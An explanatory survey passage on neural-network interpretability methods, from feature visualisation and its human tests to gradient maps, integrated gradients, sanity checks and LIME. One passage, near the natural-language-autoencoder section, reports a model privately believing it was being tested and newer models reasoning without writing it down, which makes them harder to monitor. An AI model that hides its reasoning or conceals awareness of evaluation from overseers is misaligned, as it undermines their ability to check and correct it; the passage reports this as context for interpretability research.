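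The image also shows an extreme input rather than a typical one. In the loan model, the equivalent is the applicant with the highest possible score, 60 points, who has a job and no debt. This example correctly shows what the model favours, but not what an applicant with both a job and a debt would score, or how much either feature affects other applicants' scores.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, mention the related objection that a unit might also respond at 70% of its maximum to a quite different pattern, which an image made to maximise the unit's response would not show. That weaker pattern could be far more common in real photographs than the strongest one.

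### Testing the images on people

Borowski and colleagues tested whether the images help people predict how a unit will respond. They used InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier from the mid-2010s, and constructed the images with the 2017 Distill method. Participants saw reference images that excited a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs they thought would excite it more. One photograph came from each end of the unit's response range, which made the task about as easy as possible.

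In the main experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with natural ones, which were photographs that had activated the unit most or least. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they did little better than chance (50%). A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the result and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

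The synthetic images were therefore informative, but less so than photographs, a much simpler alternative. The task probably favoured photographs somewhat, because participants had to judge photographs, and it is easier to match photographs with other photographs than with synthetic images. The researchers chose photographs for the questions because users of a classifier need to understand how it handles real images.

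Synthetic images might still help to separate features that occur together in photographs. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so a set of photographs may not show which of the two excites a unit. An image constructed from noise should contain only what matters to the unit's activity. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* For each unit, they made two copies of a photograph that excited it strongly. They covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each copy, placed to reduce the unit's activity as much as possible in one and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that would excite the unit more. Someone who knew that a unit responded to eyes would choose the copy with visible eyes.

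The experiment involved 323 online workers, and two of the researchers did the task as experts. Each worker saw either no reference images or one type: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot.

| Reference images | Correct: which photograph excites the unit more? | Correct: which covered copy excites it more? |
|---|---|---|
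| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Other images | 92% (photographs) | 66–67% (photographs, mixed or blurred) |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

Synthetic images did not help people significantly more than the other types, and every type was only slightly better than no images. Simple rules that ignored the unit, such as choosing the copy in which the main object was uncovered, were right 63% of the time. The experts did only one to six percentage points better than the workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. Results varied a lot between units, and people did very well on a few. One easy unit seemed to respond to a combination of yellow and black. Squares of a fixed size cannot exactly cover the part of an image that causes the unit's response, which limits how precise an understanding the task can detect.

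These experiments tested a 2017 method on an old network, and their percentages may not apply to newer networks. Cammarata argues that design flaws in InceptionV1 made its later layers unusually hard to understand. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret in a retrained version with an improved design but the same size and training data, compared with almost none in the original. That figure reflects a researcher's judgement and does not measure whether other people could predict what those neurons do.

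In a 2025 study, Carnemolla and colleagues had 100 online participants compare generated images with heat maps of what a classifier had attended to in real photographs. Participants more often saw similarities of meaning and context in images made by DEXTER, and similarities of shape, texture and colour in images made by DiffExplainer, an earlier method that also uses an image generator. Fewer participants saw no similarity at all in DEXTER's images than in DiffExplainer's. An image can look relevant without helping anyone predict a unit's response, so this study does not replace the older experiments.

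### Comparing the paths of synthetic and natural images

Researchers can also test synthetic images without human participants, by comparing a network's response to them with its response to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, reasoned that a good image of the class "cat" should activate mostly the same units as photographs of cats, throughout the network. If it activates the final "cat" unit through different units, it is weak evidence of how the network recognises real cats.

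They checked this on an ordinary InceptionV1, using images made for the class units in its last layer. These units are convenient because everyone knows what each one should respond to. At every layer, the researchers measured the correlation between the activity caused by two inputs, for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with a synthetic image of its class. They then rescaled the results:

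similarity = (photograph with synthetic image − different classes) / (same class − different classes)

A value of 1 means the network processes the synthetic image and a photograph of its class as similarly as it processes two photographs of that class. A value of 0 means the synthetic image is no more similar to its class than a photograph of something else. For example, if the correlations were 0.5 for the same class, 0.3 for different classes and 0.34 for the synthetic image, the similarity would be (0.34 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2.

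The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Where it was close to 0, the activity caused by photographs of cats was no closer to the activity caused by a synthetic cat than to the activity caused by photographs of flowers or pizza. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since these respond to simple edges and textures. But the difference extended into middle layers that respond to parts of objects, and a useful picture of a cat should share those parts with real cats.

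Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the images do not explain how the network processes natural images. Their evidence supports this for class units in one network and for one way of making the images. It is weaker for units in the middle layers, because the check did not examine the images made for them. The comparison covers all units in a layer, not only those that help to recognise the cat, so part of the gap may come from things that synthetic images lack, such as a realistic background. Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, so passing it would not prove that an image is trustworthy.

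### What must already be known about the network

The same paper proves a theorem about whether anyone could use a visualisation to predict a unit's activity for some other input. It makes the generous assumption that the visualisation returns the exact inputs that give the highest and lowest activity, together with both activity values.

The loan model shows the difficulty. Its highest score is 60, for an applicant with a job and no debt, and its lowest is 10, for an applicant with a debt and no job. Many other models have exactly the same extremes, including two without any interaction:

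| Job | Debt | Loan model | 20 + 40a − 10b | 50 + 10a − 40b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| no | yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| no | no | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| yes | yes | 30 | 50 | 20 |

Someone who knows only the first two rows can guess 35, halfway between the extremes, for every other applicant and never be wrong by more than 25 points. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error if all that is known about the function is that it is a neural network, even a trained one. For every such function, another has the same extremes but differs so much elsewhere that the rule does no better than the halfway guess. This remains true if the function is also known never to fall when any input rises, or to consist of flat pieces joined together.

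Knowing the extremes also doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether an input's activity is closer to the maximum or the minimum. In the last two columns of the table, an applicant with neither a job nor a debt is closer to the minimum in one model and closer to the maximum in the other, although both models are simple sums. The extremes determine a straight-line model completely only if it has a single feature. For other functions, a known limit on how steeply the activity can change lets us answer the easier question, but only if the limit is low.

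The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so it does not contradict the 82% accuracy in the first experiment with people. Participants who saw an image full of fur could assume, usually correctly, that the unit would also respond to fur in a photograph. But they based that assumption on their experience of images, not on the fact that the image maximised the unit's response. How far a synthetic image can be trusted to show how a unit responds to another input therefore depends on what else is known about the network.

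### Images as hypotheses

Researchers who use the method respond to these results by saying that the images were never meant to be the final evidence. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that visualisation alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding of a network. Borowski and colleagues describe an approach, modelled on the natural sciences, that some users of the method favour. They study a network at length, make claims about it and keep those claims until evidence proves them wrong. They use an image to form a hypothesis about what a unit detects, then test it with other experiments.

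Critics largely accept using these images to explore a network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for that purpose but not for confirming a claim about the network, and advise always looking at real examples as well. The disagreement is mainly about how often researchers test the ideas the images suggest, a step that is tempting to skip when an image is convincing.

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) visualises learned directions in a layer's activity instead of individual neurons. A second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite the layer's activity as a combination of patterns, only a few of which are strongly active for any one image. Each pattern is a direction, and activation maximisation can produce an image for it just as for a neuron. For one direction in a ten-class image classifier, the image started as noise, developed circular shapes and ended as objects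 with the dimpled texture of golf balls.

The next stage changes the classifier itself. If a direction contributes an amount c to one of the numbers in the layer, the method multiplies the final-layer weights attached to that number by 1 − α|c|, or by zero if this is negative, where α is the strength of the edit. With c = 0.5, an edit of strength 1 halves the weights and an edit of strength 2 sets them to zero. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the direction instead. When Flovik suppressed the direction for churches, the classifier's accuracy on churches fell almost to zero, with little effect on the other classes.

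The edits also revealed effects that no picture would have shown. One direction responded to tower-like shapes in photographs of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, presumably because the classifier can also recognise a church by other parts, such as stained glass. Suppressing it also slightly increased accuracy for chain saws, which have no obvious connection to towers. The direction therefore matters for certain predictions. However, the label "tower" came from looking at the photographs that activated the direction most, and the edits do not test whether a different label would fit better.

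Learned directions seem to matter most in vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. Yamauchi and colleagues tested whether a classifier would assign a constructed image the same class it had predicted for the original photograph. The convolutional network ResNet-50 did so for 92% of images made from individual neurons. A vision transformer did so for only 11% of such images, but for 99% of images made from learned directions. The test measures agreement with the classifier that guided the construction of the images, not whether a person would recognise anything in them.

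### From pictures to words

Activation maximisation is hard to apply to language models because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed slightly. Researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model instead and collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, a simpler method that Erhan and colleagues had set aside. These passages correspond to the photographs that did well in the experiments with people.

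Cammarata recalls that in a 2023 study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Another 2023 project used a language model to write the explanations and could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most lenient measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

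Those figures depend on how much weak activity is included, and an image of a unit's maximum response has the same problem. One neuron responds most strongly to text about the Titanic. At lower levels, it also responds to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activity seemed unrelated but turned out to predict that the next word would be "boat", which the analysis tool had missed because it covered only earlier words. Cammarata sees such links as natural extensions of one job, but a stricter rater could count several jobs. The work has not settled the matter, and The Information covered it under the headline *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

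Other recent methods translate a model's internal activity directly into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe improvements to the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a language model represents at its middle layers. The lens uses a table of slopes averaged over many positions in a text. Very noisy slopes at some positions spoil the average, so they now sort the model's activity into groups, fit a table to each and largely discard the groups that give poor results. In their tests, the new version found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably.

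In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (May 2026) train two copies of a language model together to produce whole written descriptions of the model's internal activity. The first copy turns the list of numbers that makes up the activity at one point into a description, and the second has to recover the numbers from the description alone. The more accurately it recovers them, the more information about the activity the description must contain. Unlike a synthetic image, the description is a local explanation, because it concerns the model's state while it processes one particular text.

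Anthropic used the method before releasing its model Claude Opus 4.6. Some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. This confirmation matters because training rewards the two copies for recovering the numbers, not for writing true or even understandable descriptions. Although the descriptions became more informative during training, a fluent description can still be wrong about the model, as a clear image can.

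Lindsey says that methods that inspect a model's internal activity have become more urgent because developers can monitor a model by reading its output and written reasoning, but more of a capable model's thinking may take place without being written down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigations of unwanted behaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its output may not show.

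## Heat maps of the pixels behind one classification, from 2013

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, the 2013 paper that made synthetic images of whole classes, also displayed the slopes of a class's score as an image. Activation maximisation follows these slopes to change the pixels, but this second method leaves the photograph unchanged. The resulting heat map is a local explanation for one photograph and one class.

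### The gradient map

Close to a photograph x₀, a network's score S for a class is roughly a sum of straight-line effects:

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), where wᵢ is the slope ∂S/∂xᵢ at x₀

A single calculation, running backwards through the network, gives all the slopes. Each colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and the researchers kept the largest, ignoring signs. A bright spot therefore marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot, up or down. The loan applicant's slopes were 20 for the job and −30 for the debt, so the debt would be brighter.

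The researchers used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With five guesses per photograph, their error rate was 46.4%. The winning system's was 29.9%, but it had learned from photographs with the objects' positions marked, while this network had learned only from class names. The boxes also depended on a separate step that extended the marked area to neighbouring regions of similar colour.

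### Noise and saturation

One well-known problem with gradient maps is that they look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed a photograph by an amount too small to see and found that the slopes for a single pixel varied widely, although the network kept classifying the image correctly. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has the same problem. Its graph looks almost the same as the line f(x) = x, but its slope varies between −9 and 11.

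Their remedy is to average the gradient over n copies of the image, each with fresh random noise added to its pixels:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ (gradient of S at x + noise)

In the example, the average slope is about 1, which describes the function much better than the slope at any one point. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10–20% of the pixel range and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. However, they judged the maps by eye and acknowledged that the scattered pixels might matter to the network, so a cleaner map is easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. SmoothGrad leaves the loan explanation unchanged at 20 and −30, because each slope there changes linearly and the noise averages out.

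The other problem is saturation, in which a decisive feature has a slope of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example that amounts to

f(x) = min(x, 1)

Raising x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature, so it must be responsible for the whole increase. But f is flat above x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Similarly, when a network gives an image a very high score for "dog", a small change to any one pixel may not affect the score. Averaging the gradient over nearby points helps only if the noise is large enough to reach the sloping part of f.

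### Grad-CAM

Gradient maps also distinguish poorly between classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for the two can look nearly identical. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore worked with the last convolutional layer, whose channels respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects but still record where in the image each pattern occurs. If Aᵏ is the grid of activity in channel k, and the grid has Z cells, the method first averages the slopes of the class score over the grid:

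αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏ (summed over all cells)

It then uses these averages as weights for the channels:

heat in a cell = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aᵏ in that cell)

Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their activities are 4 and 5 gets 2 − 1 = 1. A cell where they are 1 and 6 gets 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which the formula replaces with 0. The map therefore shows only evidence for the class, and a region that counted against it looks the same as one that made no difference.

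In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph gives a smooth blob that can separate the cat from the dog but not the cat's ear from its eye. Boxes drawn from Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5% with one guess, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps on the same network. There are now many variants. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, finds that they mostly change how they weight the channels, and that no variant is best at everything.

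### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by adding up slopes along the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. For an image, the baseline is usually completely black, and the path is a series of images that brighten steadily into the photograph. The attribution for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

or, in words, the change in the feature times its average slope along the path. For min(x, 1), the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole increase.

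Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus:

1. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the prediction at position α on the path, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x).
2. By the chain rule, g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slopes taken at that position.
3. By the fundamental theorem, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′).
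4. Integrating the sum in step 2 one term at a time gives IG₁ + IG₂ + …, so the attributions also add up to f(x) − f(x′).

In practice, a program averages the slopes at 20 to 300 points on the path. If the attributions do not add up to roughly the total that completeness requires, the program needs more points.

The loan model, f = 20 + 40a − 10b − 20ab, shows how the result differs from the gradient. On the path from an applicant with neither a job nor a debt to one with both, a and b both equal α at position α. The slope for the job is 40 − 20α, which falls from 40 to 20 and averages 30. The slope for the debt is −10 − 20α, which averages −20. These averages are the attributions, and they add up to 10, the difference between the applicants' scores of 30 and 20.

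The gradient ranks the debt first (−30, against 20 for the job), while integrated gradients rank the job first (30, against −20 for the debt). They disagree because of the interaction term, −20ab. At the applicant's own position, this term lowers both slopes by 20. Along the path from the baseline, it lowers them by only 10 on average, so integrated gradients assign half of the term to each feature. Integrated gradients explain why this score differs from the baseline's, but they don't show what clearing the debt would achieve, a limit that later theorems make precise.

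### Choosing the baseline

Changing the baseline changes the answer again:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Job | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither job nor debt | 20 | +30 | −20 | +10 |
| Average input (a = b = ½) | 30 | +12.5 | −12.5 | 0 |
| Job, no debt | 60 | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Debt, no job | 10 | +20 | 0 | +20 |

A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline scores zero because the formula multiplies its slope by the difference between the two values. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black counts as zero, a map multiplied by the pixel values will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

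Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no recognisable content, such as a black image or random noise. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average input, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. None of these is neutral in every application, since a black pixel in a medical scan, for example, may be informative.

The path is also a choice, since the proof of completeness works for any smooth path. In the loan model, adding the job first and the debt second gives them 40 and −30, while the opposite order gives them 20 and −10. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated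 Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves four replacements, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method in a given class that meets a certain set of requirements. These proofs are a reason to prefer the method only for users who accept those requirements.

Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find a design flaw in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms received identical attributions although they had different neighbours, because the flaw kept the network from properly combining information about atoms with information about their bonds.

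### Randomising the network

Most early papers judged heat maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an edge detector, which outlines objects in a picture without using any network, produces images very similar to some heat maps. They proposed two tests that a heat-map method should pass before anyone relies on it.

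In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. They compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. The tests covered a large ImageNet classifier and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

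Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values at many steps on the way back through the network, which gives very sharp pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the attributions. When they did, the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When they removed the signs, as in many published pictures, the correlation stayed high, and a bird in one photograph remained visible after several stages of randomisation. This happens because the formula multiplies by the pixel values, and even random numbers multiplied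 by a picture of a bird give something that looks like a bird.

### The debate over the checks

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) raised the first objection before the final paper appeared. Their *A Note about* replied to an earlier version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which had used only unsigned maps. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, any network gives these pixels an attribution of exactly zero, and the shared zeros push the correlation between maps towards 1. Excluding these pixels lowered the correlation to about 0.4, roughly what results from multiplying the same digit by two unrelated lists of random numbers. Restoring the signs lowered it to zero.

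The final paper therefore reported signed and unsigned results side by side. Changed signs are of little help to viewers if the picture looks the same. The two groups largely agree about the numbers, and Sundararajan and Taly accept that the way people see the maps needs more work.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. If a photograph contains a single centred object, a random network and a trained one may both respond mostly to that object, and similar maps would then be correct for both. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks were known to differ. In one, each image paired an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with another that did not, such as a baboon. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for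 the trained one. The method can therefore reflect what a network has learned, but a user still cannot tell whether a sharp map of an ordinary photograph reflects the learning or just the edges in the image.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) made a more basic criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The check gives better scores to maps that change more, and pure noise changes most. They proved that, under mild conditions, a map unrelated to the original gets the best expected score on a similarity measure that the 2018 paper used. They also showed that randomising the top layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map should show the lake as dark both before and after the top layers are randomised. When they covered parts of the image and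 measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation clearly did better than gradients and integrated gradients, although it had ranked below them in the randomisation check.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) had meanwhile shown that some methods pass after a small modification, which compares the attributions for all labels and removes pixels that better support another label. The check is therefore most useful for casting doubt on maps that stay the same after randomisation. Passing it is weak evidence that a map is faithful, and the size of the change is a poor way to rank methods.

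Researchers still use it in this role. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image classifier. *LAYER* (2025), which attributes predictions of back pain to layers of tissue, reports that its scores became much smaller when the network's weights were random. This suggests the scores depend on what the network learned, but smaller scores do not necessarily mean that the ranking of the tissues changed.

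### How researchers score heat maps now

A heat map can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relied on. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) instead uses two kinds of indirect score. Localisation scores measure whether the heat falls on an object that a person has marked, so they penalise a faithful map if the network used the background. Deletion and insertion scores avoid this by removing or restoring the hottest pixels first and recording how quickly the network's confidence changes. Heat maps are now also used in training. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rewards an image-reasoning model based on its heat maps, after checking the maps with deletion and insertion tests.

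Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs throughout. Their results for Grad-CAM show how much depends on the localisation score:

| Classifier | Hottest pixel inside a box around the object | Share of heat on the object itself |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 98% | 58% |
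| Swin-B (transformer) | 100% | 51% |
| EfficientViT-B2 (transformer) | 55% | 27% |
| Random map | 61% | 18% |

A near-perfect score in the first column means little because the boxes covered more than half of a typical photograph. On the stricter measure, none of the six methods tested put more than 60% of its heat on the object for any classifier. Grad-CAM did badly on EfficientViT-B2, whose last layer spreads information across the whole image. The methods ranked differently from one classifier to another, with an average correlation of only 0.35 between rankings. A common faithfulness score could not distinguish the methods under its usual settings.

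Deletion tests have the same weakness as partial dependence plots, because both run the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured the effect of this weakness on a classifier of breast MRI scans. When they covered the hottest patches in black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order of patches scored 0.355, where a lower score means that confidence fell faster. The black patches apparently confused the network wherever they were. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network, so that it never processed them, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. Grad-CAM was clearly better than chance, which the black patches had almost completely hidden. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods may not hold for stronger models.

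Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much a map changes when the photograph changes slightly, on a scale where 0 means no change. On ResNet-50, gradient maps scored 0.77 and integrated gradients 0.89, compared with 0.24 for SmoothGrad and 0.27 for Grad-CAM. On ViT-B/16, an early vision transformer, Grad-CAM's score rose to 1.94. Attention rollout, which traces how the transformer passes information between parts of the image, produced the most stable maps on ViT-B/16, scoring 0.09. But those maps were nearly flat, and their hottest pixel fell inside the object's box about as often as a randomly chosen pixel would.

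## LIME and the straight-line approximation of one prediction, from 2016

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only a model that returns a number, whereas most of the heat-map methods above need the slopes inside a neural network. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed fitting a linear model with few terms to the complicated model's predictions near one input. The coefficients of this surrogate model are the explanation.

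### Fitting the surrogate

LIME explains one prediction in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Create variants of the input by removing parts at random. A removed word disappears, and a removed patch turns grey.
3. Run the model on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is smaller the more the variant differs from the original.
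5. Fit a linear model that predicts the model's output from which parts are present, using at most K parts.

LIME can explain a prediction using parts of the input that differ from the model's own features. A text classifier may turn each word into hundreds of numbers, but the explanation can still consist of words. In a table, LIME "removes" a feature by replacing its value with another one.

If z is a variant and z′ is its list of ones and zeros (part present or absent), LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

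Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over all variants. The first term is the surrogate's squared error, weighted by closeness π(z). The second, Ω(g), is a penalty for complexity, which in the original paper is zero for up to K parts and infinite beyond that. Trying every set of K parts would take too long, so the program first selects K of them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

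The weight comes from an exponential kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ is the kernel width. A small σ gives weight only to variants very close to the original.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits of this design. Patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because a photograph stays sepia whichever patch is missing. If the model curves sharply even close to the input, no straight line will fit it well. They suggest measuring how well the line fits and showing the result to the user.

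### LIME on the loan model

The loan applicant has two removable parts, a job and a debt, so there are four variants. If D² is the number of parts removed, each removal multiplies a variant's weight by k = exp(−1/σ²).

| Variant | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Job and debt (the applicant) | 1 | 30 |
| Debt only | k | 10 |
| Job only | k | 60 |
| Neither | k² | 20 |

Among the variants with a job, those with a debt carry a share 1/(1 + k) of the weight. Among the variants without a job, the share is k/(k + k²), which is also 1/(1 + k). Call this share p. Because it is the same in both groups, the two features are independent in the weighted data, and the least-squares slope for the job is simply the average score with a job minus the average without one. A job adds 20 points when there is a debt and 40 when there is not, so

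slope for the job = 20p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 20p

A debt subtracts 30 points when there is a job and 10 when there is not, so

slope for the debt = −30p − 10(1 − p) = −10 − 20p

| Kernel | k | p | Job | Debt | Surrogate's score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | near 0 | near 1 | 20 | −30 | 30 |
| Narrow | 0.25 | 0.8 | 24 | −26 | 30.8 |
| Wider | 1/3 | 0.75 | 25 | −25 | 31.25 |
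| Equal weights | 1 | 0.5 | 30 | −20 | 35 |

The debt matters more if k is below one third, and the job matters more if k is above it, so changing only the kernel width can reverse the ranking for the same applicant and model. The very narrow kernel reproduces the gradient, while equal weights reproduce the integrated gradients measured from an applicant with neither a job nor a debt. The match with integrated gradients partly holds more generally. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each image patch.

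The width also affects how much the explanations of neighbouring cases differ. For an applicant with a job but no debt, the same calculation gives a slope of 20 + 20p for the job. With k = 0.25 this is 36, compared with 24 for the applicant who has a debt. With equal weights both slopes are 30, which is wrong for both applicants.

### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by applying it to models whose features they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to recognise positive reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to ten words for any one review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of these words. A simpler method, which repeatedly removed the most influential word until the prediction changed, did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. The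 test shows that LIME can find the right words in small models, but it did not check the sizes of the coefficients. It also could not include large networks, because nobody has a list of correct words for them.

A second set of experiments used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". It was right on 94.0% of test posts, but LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject and trained another version of the classifier without many of the misleading words:

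| Classifier | Accuracy on test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone relying on test accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier. Online workers with no training in machine learning were good at picking the better one when they compared explanations from the two. Other workers marked words that the original classifier should ignore. After three rounds, which took each sequence of workers about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues note that many researchers had published classifiers for these posts without noticing the flaw.

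Each explanation covers only one post, so the choice of posts matters. The researchers wrote a procedure that looks for a small set of posts whose explanations together include as many of the generally important words as possible. Workers did better with posts chosen this way than with random ones.

The best-known experiment involved a classifier of wolves and huskies. The researchers trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it duly learned to answer "wolf" whenever it saw snow or a light background. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations:

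| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built this bad classifier to see whether people would notice the problem. The study therefore provides evidence that explanations help trained people spot a planted flaw, but not that ordinary image classifiers tell wolves from huskies by the snow. It was also small and had no comparison group that looked again at the photographs without explanations. The students did not judge a sound classifier, so the results cannot show whether explanations would also reduce trust in one.

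### Random samples and tiny weights

LIME can use every variant when there are only two features. A photograph with 20 patches has over a million variants, so LIME draws a random sample of them, and two runs on the same photograph can give different explanations.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested LIME on artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and in each region three features determined the label. They trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. The three features LIME selected varied between runs. They were often wrong, because LIME tended to pick features that separate the regions instead of the ones that determine the label within a region. For one point, the researchers repeated the test with variants drawn from a range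 ten times narrower, and LIME then found the right features.

LIME was much more stable on another model, which Zhang and colleagues trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Over 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. Its instability therefore depends on the model and the data, and a user can check for it by running LIME several times.

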